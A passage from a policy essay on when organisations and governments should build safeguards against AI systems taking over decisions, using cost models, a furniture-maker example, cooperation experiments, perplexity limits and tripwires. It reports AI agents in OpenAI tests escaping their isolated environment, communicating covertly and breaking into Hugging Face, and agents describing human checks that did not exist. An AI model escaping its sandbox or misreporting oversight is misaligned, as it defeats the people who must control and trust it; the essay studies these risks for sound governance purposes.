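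The part about embarrassment is less convincing now. By November 2026 a forecasting group was publicly predicting superhuman AI researchers within about a year, and the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing in the press about handing decisions to AI. Saying that powerful AI may be close no longer takes much courage, but people still disagree about what to do.

One reader of the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood, and suggested choosing a semi-arbitrary advance in AI and training people to respond to it. This seems right. As noted earlier, a board can choose a moment of handoff even though nobody will discover one. A handover inside a company needs such a convention even more than the arrival of AGI does, because an AI system could run a firm for years while the managers sincerely denied it, whereas everyone knew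 about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

Yudkowsky was mainly worried about acting too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats acting too early as a danger as well. The review, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, recommends no particular policy but describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks.

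### The argument and its premises

Put together, these ideas give the following argument.

1. An AI system may come to run an organisation, and from then on the organisation needs safeguards that it didn't need before.
2. The people responsible will probably recognise this late.
3. Once they decide to act, the safeguards will take a long time to build.
4. A month without safeguards after the AI system takes over costs more than a month of having them too early.
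5. Therefore, people should start building safeguards before they can tell that an AI system is in charge, and the less clear the threshold is, the earlier they should start.

The conclusion's claim about starting early needs less support than its claim about unclear thresholds, because it depends only on safeguards taking a long time to put in place. If a firm knew that an AI system would take over on 1 March 2029, and its safeguards needed 18 months, it would still have to start by September 2027.

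If the threshold is unclear, the furniture maker's directors may be unable to tell whether the AI system has already taken over, or they may not know when it will. Both are reasons for concern, but they have different effects on the best time to prepare. The claim that an unclear threshold calls for an even earlier start treats them as the same problem.

### If nobody can tell that it has happened

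Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that some measure of an AI system's control doubles every *d* months, that people take *D* months to notice that it has crossed their threshold, and that they then need *R* months to respond. By the time the safeguards work, the measure has grown by a factor of

2^((*D* + *R*)/*d*).

Suppose the furniture maker's AI system controls £10,000 of unchecked spending a month when it crosses the threshold, and this amount doubles every six months.

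| Detection delay | Response time | Growth | Unchecked spending when safeguards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 8-fold | £80,000 a month |
| 12 months | 18 months | 32-fold | £320,000 a month |
| 12 months | 6 months | 8-fold | £80,000 a month |

A year's delay in noticing makes the problem four times as large. But if preparing early cuts a firm's response time from 18 months to six, the firm ends up with a problem the same size as if it had noticed at once and prepared nothing. This is the strongest argument for early preparation. The directors may be unable to notice the problem sooner, but they can speed up the response by retraining staff and keeping their own means of checking the figures.

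Uncertainty about the detection delay raises the expected growth, because a longer delay adds more growth than an equally shorter one prevents. If the delay is equally likely to be zero or 24 months, it still averages 12 months, but the growth is either 8-fold or 128-fold, an average of 68-fold.

The firm could also set an earlier warning line. With the same year's delay, the line would have to be at about £310 for safeguards to be working by the time unchecked spending reaches £10,000. Many firms whose spending would never have grown much further would also cross a line that low.

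The amount the AI system controls can't keep doubling, though, because it can't exceed the furniture maker's total spending. If that total is only £200,000 a month, the system can't control £320,000. Once it controls everything, further delay prolongs its control but doesn't extend it to more money. Unchecked spending is also only a proxy for harm. If the system buys good timber at fair prices, the extra £240,000 may do no damage.

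### If nobody knows when it will happen

A second illustration deals with uncertainty about the date. Let *L* be the cost of each month of being late, and *C* the cost of each month of being ready too early. *C* includes the salaries of people who check figures that don't yet need checking, and the lost benefits of whatever the firm stopped the AI system from doing.

Putting off readiness by another month costs *L* if the AI system has already taken over and saves *C* if it hasn't. The firm should therefore keep putting it off until the probability that the system has taken over reaches

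*C* / (*C* + *L*).

The best date to be prepared by leaves a 10% chance of being late if being late is nine times as bad as being early, and a 90% chance if the reverse is true. Compare a firm that expects the takeover between months 24 and 36 with one that expects it at any time between now and month 60. Each considers every date in its range equally likely, so both expect it in month 30 on average.

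| | Takeover in months 24–36 | Takeover in months 0–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Being late costs nine times as much | Ready by month 25.2 | Ready by month 6 |
| Both cost the same | Ready by month 30 | Ready by month 30 |
| Being early costs nine times as much | Ready by month 34.8 | Ready by month 54 |

Wider uncertainty moves the best date 19 months earlier in the top row, 19 months later in the bottom row, and not at all in the middle row. The argument that we should hurry because we don't know when it will happen is therefore valid only for people who have already shown that being late is the worse mistake.

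An unclear threshold can make early preparation much more urgent. If the safeguards take 18 months to build, a firm that wants them by month 25 can start in month seven, but one that wants them by month six should have started a year ago, and the best it can do is start today.

The same firm may belong in different rows for different preparations. Noting who proposed each decision takes only a few hours a month. Forbidding the AI system to draft budgets means losing the benefit of what it does well every month, and that loss might outweigh the gains for years. Two people who disagree about whether to "prepare early" may both be right if they have different preparations in mind.

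The illustration also shows what better forecasts are worth. When being late costs nine times as much as being early, the firm with the narrow range can expect to lose 5.4*C* and the firm with the wide range 27*C*, even if each picks its best date. Narrowing the range would therefore be worth up to 21.6*C* to the second firm, which is the cost of being ready nearly two years too soon.

### Waiting in order to learn

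The firms in that illustration choose a date and keep to it, but real firms can wait, learn something and choose again. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area when the benefits are uncertain and the development is permanent. Waiting keeps both choices open, so anyone who will know more later should count the loss of that choice against developing now, even if the project looks worthwhile on present evidence.

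Opponents of early rules on AI can reason in the same way, because rules are hard to repeal once an agency enforces them and some companies profit from them. Suppose safeguards cost the furniture maker 10, and it can't get the money back. There is a 30% chance that it needs them, in which case it will lose 8 in the first year without them and another 40 after that. If the firm waits a year and then finds out for certain whether it needs them, its expected cost is 0.3 × (8 + 10) = 5.4. This is less than the 10 it would spend by buying them now, so it should wait.

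But this assumes that the firm will know after a year whether it needs the safeguards. If it does need them but has only a 50% chance of finding evidence of that, and carries on without them otherwise, the expected cost of waiting rises to 0.3 × (8 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40) = 9.9, and waiting has almost no advantage left. If the firm learns nothing during the year, it ends up buying the safeguards anyway, at an expected cost of 12.4.

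An unclear threshold therefore weakens the case for waiting if it will stay unclear. Some of the present confusion probably won't last. METR's longer tasks have already made it easier to compare strong models, and a few years of records would let managers see a trend that they can't see in six months. But no amount of evidence will establish the approval rate at which approval becomes a formality, so a government gains nothing by waiting for it.

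Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also depends on which step is harder to undo. In their case, developing the land was harder to undo, so the cautious choice was to leave it alone. Both the rules for AI and the handover to it can become permanent. But a rule can have an expiry date, whereas a firm that has lost everyone who knew how to draw up a budget may need years to train replacements. If the handover is harder to reverse, the value of waiting is a reason to delay the handover rather than the rules.

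Temporary restraint has worked before. In the early 1970s biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because a few experts feared a catastrophe, though others thought the fear absurd. After assessing the risks, they resumed the research under tighter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that either good risk management or luck could explain this, but in either case the pause did not become permanent. Scientific research was an easy case, though, because public bodies paid for much of it and the researchers knew one another. A pause at a company that competes for customers would be harder to arrange and to end on time.

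### Rules that fix the wrong definition

Early rules can also contain mistakes that later evidence doesn't easily correct. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how rules for a vaguely defined technology can cover harmless activities, miss dangerous ones, or be avoided by researchers who slightly change their methods. Clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research failed in this last way.

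The AI companies' experience supports this worry. OpenAI and Microsoft kept revising the AGI clause in their contract, and Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated research within months. Two companies can amend a contract quickly once they agree, but a legislature that had copied an early version of the clause or the threshold into law might still be using it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, have made the broader version of this objection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue against restricting who may build powerful AI, because this would concentrate it in a few companies and could leave society more fragile. They prefer measures that help society withstand harm whatever form it takes. In another essay that year they argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability will produce sudden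 effects. If they are right, a law that came into force when somebody announced AGI would start at an arbitrary time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a strong argument against rules that depend on one definition, but a much weaker one against preparation in general, and they want a good deal of preparation themselves.

A related dispute in 2025 was about how much evidence should come before regulation. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof can become an excuse for delay, as it did with tobacco and fossil fuels. Companies also hold much of the evidence about AI and may have little reason to produce more. The three therefore wanted early rules designed to bring evidence to light. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, writing in *Science* that summer, wanted evidence to guide policy, but they too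 wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence. A duty to report incidents can begin with a rough definition, because a company that reports too much only does some extra paperwork, whereas a ban with the same definition might stop useful work.

Preparing for an outcome can bring it about. Collingridge called one version of this the *hedging circle*. Energy planners who expected demand to rise built more supply, people adjusted to the plentiful energy, and demand rose. Argentina's bill for automated companies could have a similar effect. It would impose duties on such companies but also give founders a recognised way to set one up, so there might be more of them than if the government had done nothing.

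### Does slow change leave time to adapt?

If AI systems take over organisations gradually, people may not need to prepare. They can deal with each problem as it appears, as governments did with car exhausts. A firm that hands over one task a year, for example, has a year to learn from each. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to learn how to use new technology.

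This may well be true of furniture makers, but AI companies are different because they adopt their own models at once and know how to use them. In August 2026, Anthropic already rated Claude as leading about a quarter of its research work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives the most developed reply. It argues that people could lose influence over their institutions without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People also lose the means to correct this, since a strike has little force when the employer doesn't need the strikers. Changes in one area can weaken the checks in another, for example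 if companies that run on AI use their profits to influence the government.

The same thing can happen on a small scale inside the furniture maker. Suppose the managers could at first take back the budget within six months, and that each half-year of relying on the AI system adds three months to that, because people leave or forget how the work is done. After two years they would need 18 months. The slow pace gave them two years to act, but the time they need tripled over that period. Gradual change therefore helps mainly people who respond while it is happening, rather than waiting until they are sure.

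Kulveit and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the process they describe across a whole society. The argument also seems less convincing for one firm than for an economy. If the furniture maker drifts badly, its customers can buy chairs elsewhere and its bank can refuse to lend. Those outside checks fail only if the other firms and the bank drift in the same direction, which is more likely if they all use the same few models. But competition could speed up the drift, because a firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't.

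So the reply shows that the directors shouldn't be reassured by the pace of a handover, though it doesn't show that a slow handover is as dangerous as a sudden one. They should ask whether they are becoming less able to reverse it, and they can find out by occasionally drawing up a budget without the system.

### Aliens, and other things without an alarm

In his essay, Yudkowsky borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw a spaceship that would reach Earth in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. A reader of the essay objected that the space industry has no alarm for an alien invasion either, and nobody thinks it should build one. Many other imaginable disasters would also come without a clear warning. If the lack of a warning were enough to make preparation urgent, people would have to prepare for all of them.

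The difference is that Russell's astronomers have seen the spaceship, whereas a firm may doubt that an AI system will ever run it. Under the formula for the best ready date, if being late costs nine times as much as being early, preparation becomes worthwhile once the chance that the event has happened passes 10%. A firm that sees only a 5% chance of an AI system ever running it never reaches that point. For preparation to become worthwhile, being late would have to cost more than 19 times as much as being early. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, it would have to cost about a million times as much.

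An argument for preparing early needs evidence for the size of the loss as well as its probability. Otherwise, anyone could justify any precaution against anything by claiming that the loss would be enormous.

The leading AI companies say openly that they are trying to automate their own research, and they publish figures on their progress. Even Mowshowitz, who doubts the most aggressive dates, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only somewhat below one half. The models might still not end up in charge of these companies, but it would be hard to defend a probability below 10% for the next several years. The possible loss is also large, because a mistake in how one of these companies trains its models could affect everyone who uses them.

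A furniture maker also has a fair chance of gradually coming under an AI system's control, but this would mostly harm its owners, staff and creditors. The argument for early preparation is therefore strong for a handful of AI companies and modest for most others, which probably need little more than good records and a few people who can still do the work without AI.

### The break-in of July 2026

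An incident has since tested some of these premises. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The case shows how long a company and a government took to recognise that AI systems had exceeded their limits, and then to respond. It can't show what a handover looks like, because the agents weren't running OpenAI.

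The line was clear in many of these tests, where OpenAI had not allowed the agents to use the internet or communicate with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents doing both in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the damage and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response didn't know how the agents had been communicating.

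Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion.

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. Better definitions would hardly have shortened this detection delay, because the people who saw the agents cross the threshold easily recognised it. The news either didn't reach the people who could act on it or reached them without the context that made it alarming. An unclear threshold makes this problem worse, but clarifying it isn't enough to solve the problem.

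The public argument that followed was much as Yudkowsky had predicted. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy institute IAPS, used the same phrase and expected worse incidents to follow. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, said the incident should put security leaders on alert, but not for the reasons OpenAI gave. These readings are compatible, since the agents could be alarmingly capable and OpenAI's supervision poor. But someone who blames the capability will want different safeguards from someone who blames the supervision, so the incident didn't settle what to do, even though all three accepted it as a warning.

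OpenAI responded quickly once it understood what had happened, with measures a company can take without anyone else's consent. It restricted internet access, expanded its monitoring and, Axios reports, was still holding back some work on new models in late August.

Congress was slower. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of the House proposed the FRONTIER Act, a national framework for the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The incident probably didn't prompt the bill, which would have taken more than two days to draft. On 16 September the advocacy group ARI and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents made binding federal standards necessary (ARI, 2026). The next day Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the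 11 had reached the House floor. On 4 December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law.

By then 136 days had passed since OpenAI's announcement. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks that the best models could complete had become about 2.4 times as long. Four and a half months is not slow for Congress, and a law passed in August might have dealt only with test environments. But everyone knew what had happened, so the whole delay was response time. A legislature would therefore still have reason to prepare early even if there were a perfect way to tell when AI systems cross a threshold.

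The White House moved faster because it didn't wait for a law. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it had announced a task force by 9 October. By early December the task force had given the leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

California's attorney general also announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to California, the company admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests on more than 80 occasions and had told the public about only 27 of them. If so, outsiders counting public incidents saw at most about a third of them, and would have learned little by waiting for more evidence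 of that kind. In Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a company spokesperson replied that the suit singled OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had been transparent since the incident.

California brought the case under its existing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to companies whether or not they use AI. It therefore didn't have to define when an AI system is out of control or establish who was in charge.

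## Which preparations can be agreed without a clear threshold?

California could sue OpenAI without defining "control" because the harm had already happened. Preparing for harm is harder, especially when several companies or governments must all give something up. Economists have run experiments on this problem, and the results give little hope that people will unite against a danger before they know where it begins.

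### Paying to avoid a shared loss

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes a game played by 400 students, who weren't told that it was about climate change. They played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend, enough to buy ten chips for the group at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each, plus €20 set aside to cover any losses. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but they were free to break their pledges.

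Groups that knew they needed 150 chips usually bought them, whether the loss was exactly €15 or somewhere between €10 and €20. Across these two versions, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the number needed could be anything from 100 to 200, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss. These groups proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the number, but bought about half as many chips.

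Suppose a group needs 150 chips and everyone in it plans to buy 15. A student who buys none saves €6 but gives up 75 cents of income and loses €15, so buying is the better choice. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range cuts the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student who buys it. Adding the 5 cents that every chip pays brings the benefit to 20 cents. An expensive chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so each student would rather someone else bought it.

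In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated how narrow the range of possible thresholds has to be for cooperation to hold. A player who doesn't buy an expensive chip saves 95 cents, after subtracting the income lost by not buying it. If the range is *w* chips wide, not buying also raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. Buying is worthwhile only if 15/*w* is at least 0.95, so the range can be at most about 15.8 chips wide. They compared ranges on both sides of that limit, with ten groups for each range.

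| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None | 18% |

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would have been a major achievement for scientists, but it would not have saved any of these groups.

Better information tends to arrive after people have begun to act. To reflect this, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds and gave some groups a warning halfway through. Some groups knew from the start that they needed to contribute $120, while the others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold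 reached $120, compared with three of the ten that never learned more than the original range. Four groups reached it when a warning narrowed the range to $84–156, and seven did when the warning narrowed it to $108–132. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be chance. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so even a vague warning is better than no warning.

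AI companies face a similar problem. METR could only narrow Anthropic's speed-up to between 1.1 and 2.9, and nobody knows what speed-up would make research too fast for people to supervise. When a company slows down, everyone shares the benefit but that company bears the loss. In some ways its position is worse than that of the students, who all accepted that there was a threshold and that everyone would lose the same amount by missing it. The heads of AI companies and governments don't agree on this, and some may expect to gain by getting there first.

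But companies and states deal with one another for years, can observe some of what the others do, and can sign binding agreements. The size of the loss also matters. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the same formula implies that cooperating would have been in their own interest for any range up to about 158 chips, which is wider than any range in the experiment. A company that believes the catastrophe would be enormous has a reason to hold back even if it knows only vaguely where the danger begins. Persuading companies that the danger is serious may therefore do as much for cooperation as finding out where it begins.

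Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that treaties shouldn't rely on fear of the threshold. They point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that don't take part. A country that stays out loses more in trade than it gains by letting others do the work. The equivalent for AI might be an agreement by chip makers or large customers to deal only with developers that follow the rules.

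The furniture maker doesn't have this problem when it sets its own rules, because its directors can pick a line without anyone else's consent.

### A number that every company can measure

When nobody can locate a threshold, one option is to agree on limits for something measurable instead. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number means better prediction. *Pretraining loss* is the logarithm of perplexity. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

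Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, included this in a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that didn't.

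Perplexity has two advantages as a measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A limit on perplexity would also catch improvements in how efficiently companies use computing power, which a limit on computing power would miss. That matters because efficiency seems to explain much of the recent acceleration, according to Tenobrus of METR (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

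Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that a limit on loss has serious drawbacks. The first is that it ignores *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the scores Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 on a combined measure of capability and o3 scored 149.

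A company could also make its loss look worse without weakening its model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured perplexity would be infinite. Inspectors would notice that trick, but probably not every subtler one. Kaplan still worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to behave in unintended ways.

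Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue despite the limit, using 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index that combines many benchmarks still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. On these figures, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies, and the estimate may well overstate the limit's effect, because those companies would move their best researchers to whatever remained unrestricted.

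Lawmakers have faced this problem before. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws in several countries were based on the assumption that better AI would come from larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods.

Even so, Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan wants to track loss along with how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The speed-up is the most relevant to whether people still run the research, but METR could estimate it only roughly. Companies would argue more about whether a perplexity reading mattered than about the reading itself. A company could also stay at its perplexity limit for two years while its staff gradually let the existing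 model choose every experiment.

A limit could instead use METR's time horizon, for example by requiring companies to halt when it reaches two months. The advantages are that it measures finished models and that an outside organisation does the measuring. In November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At one doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach two months about 11 months later, in the autumn of 2027. But if METR's human testers are faster or slower than typical experts by the factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier, the date moves by four months in either direction. METR would also need tasks that take people about two months. If three people each attempted 20 of these, they would do ten years of work in total, and the models might pass the limit before they finished.

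### Promising to act at a tripwire

Another response is for a company to promise what it will do if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the ability a *tripwire* and the promise an *if-then commitment*. If a model has the ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place or delay its work. One of the six tripwires in the sketch is the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. The others concern weapons, hacking and mass persuasion.

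Karnofsky expected most tests at the time to become uninformative as models improved, because they were much easier than the tasks that would make a model dangerous. He proposed pairing each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Companies would mostly use cheaper tests, since a model that fails those would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. If a model did well even on the limit eval, there would be no practical way to find out whether it had crossed the tripwire, and people should arguably act as though it might have. Anthropic did roughly this with Opus 4.6 when it wrote a report on containing the model without first establishing that the report was required.

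In December 2024 this approach looked promising. Three leading companies had published detailed frameworks, and sixteen had said they would have one by a summit in France. Karnofsky argued that companies weren't waiting for a full analysis before building larger models, so they shouldn't wait for one before committing to safeguards.

Since then, Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause regardless of its rivals, and OpenAI has added a similar exception to its own policy. Competition would have been a reason to weaken these commitments even if the tripwires had been perfectly placed. Karnofsky deliberately left enforcement out of his sketch, but it turned out to be the part that mattered. A promise to pause is easy to make while the tripwire is far away, and a company has the most reason to withdraw it as the tripwire gets close.

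Lenders deal with this problem by not leaving the decision to the borrower. A loan agreement may let the bank demand repayment if the firm's debts exceed, say, four times its annual earnings. That limit is somewhat arbitrary and well short of insolvency, but the firm can't change it alone when business turns bad. An AI company's commitment would be much stronger if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer could hold it to the original terms.

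An ordinary firm can also set a tripwire for itself. The furniture maker's directors might decide that if more than 10% of major decisions were ones that the AI system had proposed and nobody had changed or could explain, they would give it no new permissions until the managers had drawn up a budget without its help. In the two-year record described earlier, that share rose from 4% to 43%. It passed 10% between the six-month and 12-month reports, so the rule would have taken effect a year before the share reached 43%. If the alarm were false, the firm would have lost a few weeks of its managers' time. The directors could abandon the rule whenever they liked, but they have less reason to do so than an AI company has, because the rule mainly protects their own business.

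### Letting duties grow with autonomy

Limits and tripwires both impose their consequences at a single point, which gives companies a reason to stay just below it or to dispute that they have reached it. The consequences could instead increase gradually. In 2025 Zeynep Engin and David Hand proposed *dimensional governance*, which tracks how decision-making authority, autonomy and accountability shift between people and AI systems, rather than relying only on fixed categories.

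A regulator or a board could base such duties on what a system is permitted to do rather than on how capable it is. A bank that uses a powerful model to draft letters would then have few duties, while a firm that lets a crude script spend its money would have more. People also disagree less about permissions than about capability, because somebody has to grant permissions.

Suppose the furniture maker has to check one of the AI system's purchases thoroughly for every £1,000 a month that the system can spend without approval. A limit of £10,000 a month would require ten checks, and £11,000 would require eleven. Nobody has to decide when the system has become autonomous, and the firm gains nothing by keeping the limit at £9,999 or splitting one large order into several small ones. At £80,000 a month it would have to do 80 checks, and the directors might decide that such a high limit wasn't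 worth the work. The rule therefore makes handing over control more work as it proceeds, whereas without such a rule it usually becomes easier.

Permissions record only formal authority, though, and an AI system can acquire real authority without it. If the system has no permission to spend money but managers sign every budget it drafts, a rule based on spending permissions would require no checks. The rule would also have to depend on how many proposals managers adopt without being able to explain them. That number is much easier to manipulate than a spending limit, because it depends on what managers say about their own understanding. Graduated duties therefore work better for agents that act on their own than for advisers whose advice everyone follows.

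### Duties with no line to cross

In theory, a purely selfish student in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment should have bought no chips when the threshold was uncertain, but more than a third bought exactly ten, the number available at the low price. People seem willing to take cheap precautions together even when they can't agree on expensive ones.

Karnofsky leaves quick and cheap safeguards out of if-then commitments for a similar reason. People can adopt them as soon as a risk seems at all plausible, so they don't need to negotiate a trigger. Four safeguards of this kind would suit almost any organisation that lets AI systems influence important decisions.

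A *decision record* like the furniture maker's shows who or what proposed each major decision, what people changed, and why they approved it. It is most useful if it starts before managers come to rely on the system.

The organisation can also name a person responsible for what each AI system does. Argentina's government accepted a weaker version, in which the responsible person may be another company. Naming someone only settles who will be blamed, unless that person can see the system's records and switch it off.

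An incident report is triggered by an event rather than a level of control. An agent might exceed its spending limit, or describe a human check that doesn't exist, as two of Andon Labs' agents did. The firm can report either without deciding whether the agent was running anything. But California's case against OpenAI suggests that companies may not be willing to report. American aviation has long dealt with this reluctance by giving pilots some protection from penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes.

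The most useful and most expensive of the four preparations is to rehearse taking work back from the AI system. Once a year, the furniture maker's managers could draw up a budget from the firm's accounts and sales figures without seeing the system's version. They would record how long it took and what they lacked, such as a password, a supplier's contact details or someone who understood the tax rules. If the job took two weeks one year and five the next, they would know that the firm was losing the ability to manage without the system, whatever the override rate was. A rehearsal measures response time directly and also shortens it, because the managers get practice and find the gaps before an emergency.

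None of these duties prevents a handover. A firm could keep perfect records of decisions its managers no longer make, and the managers could come to treat the annual rehearsal as a formality and copy last year's budget. The duties also do little about a danger that arrives faster than anyone can respond. If every student had bought all ten cheap chips and no expensive ones, each group would have had 100 chips, the bottom of the uncertain range, where the chance of avoiding the loss is still almost zero. Cheap precautions may well be enough for the furniture maker. They are a sensible start for a company that is trying to automate AI research, but somebody still has to decide when to apply the expensive ones.

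### What 166 experts agreed on

Experts agree more on how to use thresholds than on where to set them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from researchers at Oxford, the OECD and elsewhere, reports a survey of 166 experts from autumn 2024. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds (1.54), and that a company whose system exceeds a risk threshold should examine it further before deploying it (1.49). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments alone set them (−0.42). Most thought that a company should tell the public and key stakeholders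 when it crosses a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do.

The surveyed experts were most divided over whether to define some thresholds by the computing power used in training. Supporters found such thresholds easy to measure and verify, while critics found them easy to game and quick to go out of date. But the experts widely agreed that computing power shouldn't be used alone to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The argument over perplexity two years later was much the same, and perplexity probably shouldn't be used alone either.

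Private-sector participants were less supportive of oversight. The proposal that companies notify an independent public body when they cross a capability threshold scored 0.5 among them and 1.33 among everyone else. They still leaned towards it on average, so notification is a good place to start negotiating. However, the survey questions presupposed thresholds, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem more desirable to participants.

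### Three bills before Congress

A legislature can impose the same rules on every company at once if companies can't bind themselves. Under the three serious American proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford described in early December 2026, a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models. Officials would have much of the say over what counts as dangerous, and they could presumably update their tests more easily than Congress could amend a law.

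The proposals differ in what triggers their main duties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A release has a date, so nobody would have to detect it, though the regulator would still have to decide which models are advanced. But a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company would have fewer requirements to meet before the regulator objected to a particular model.

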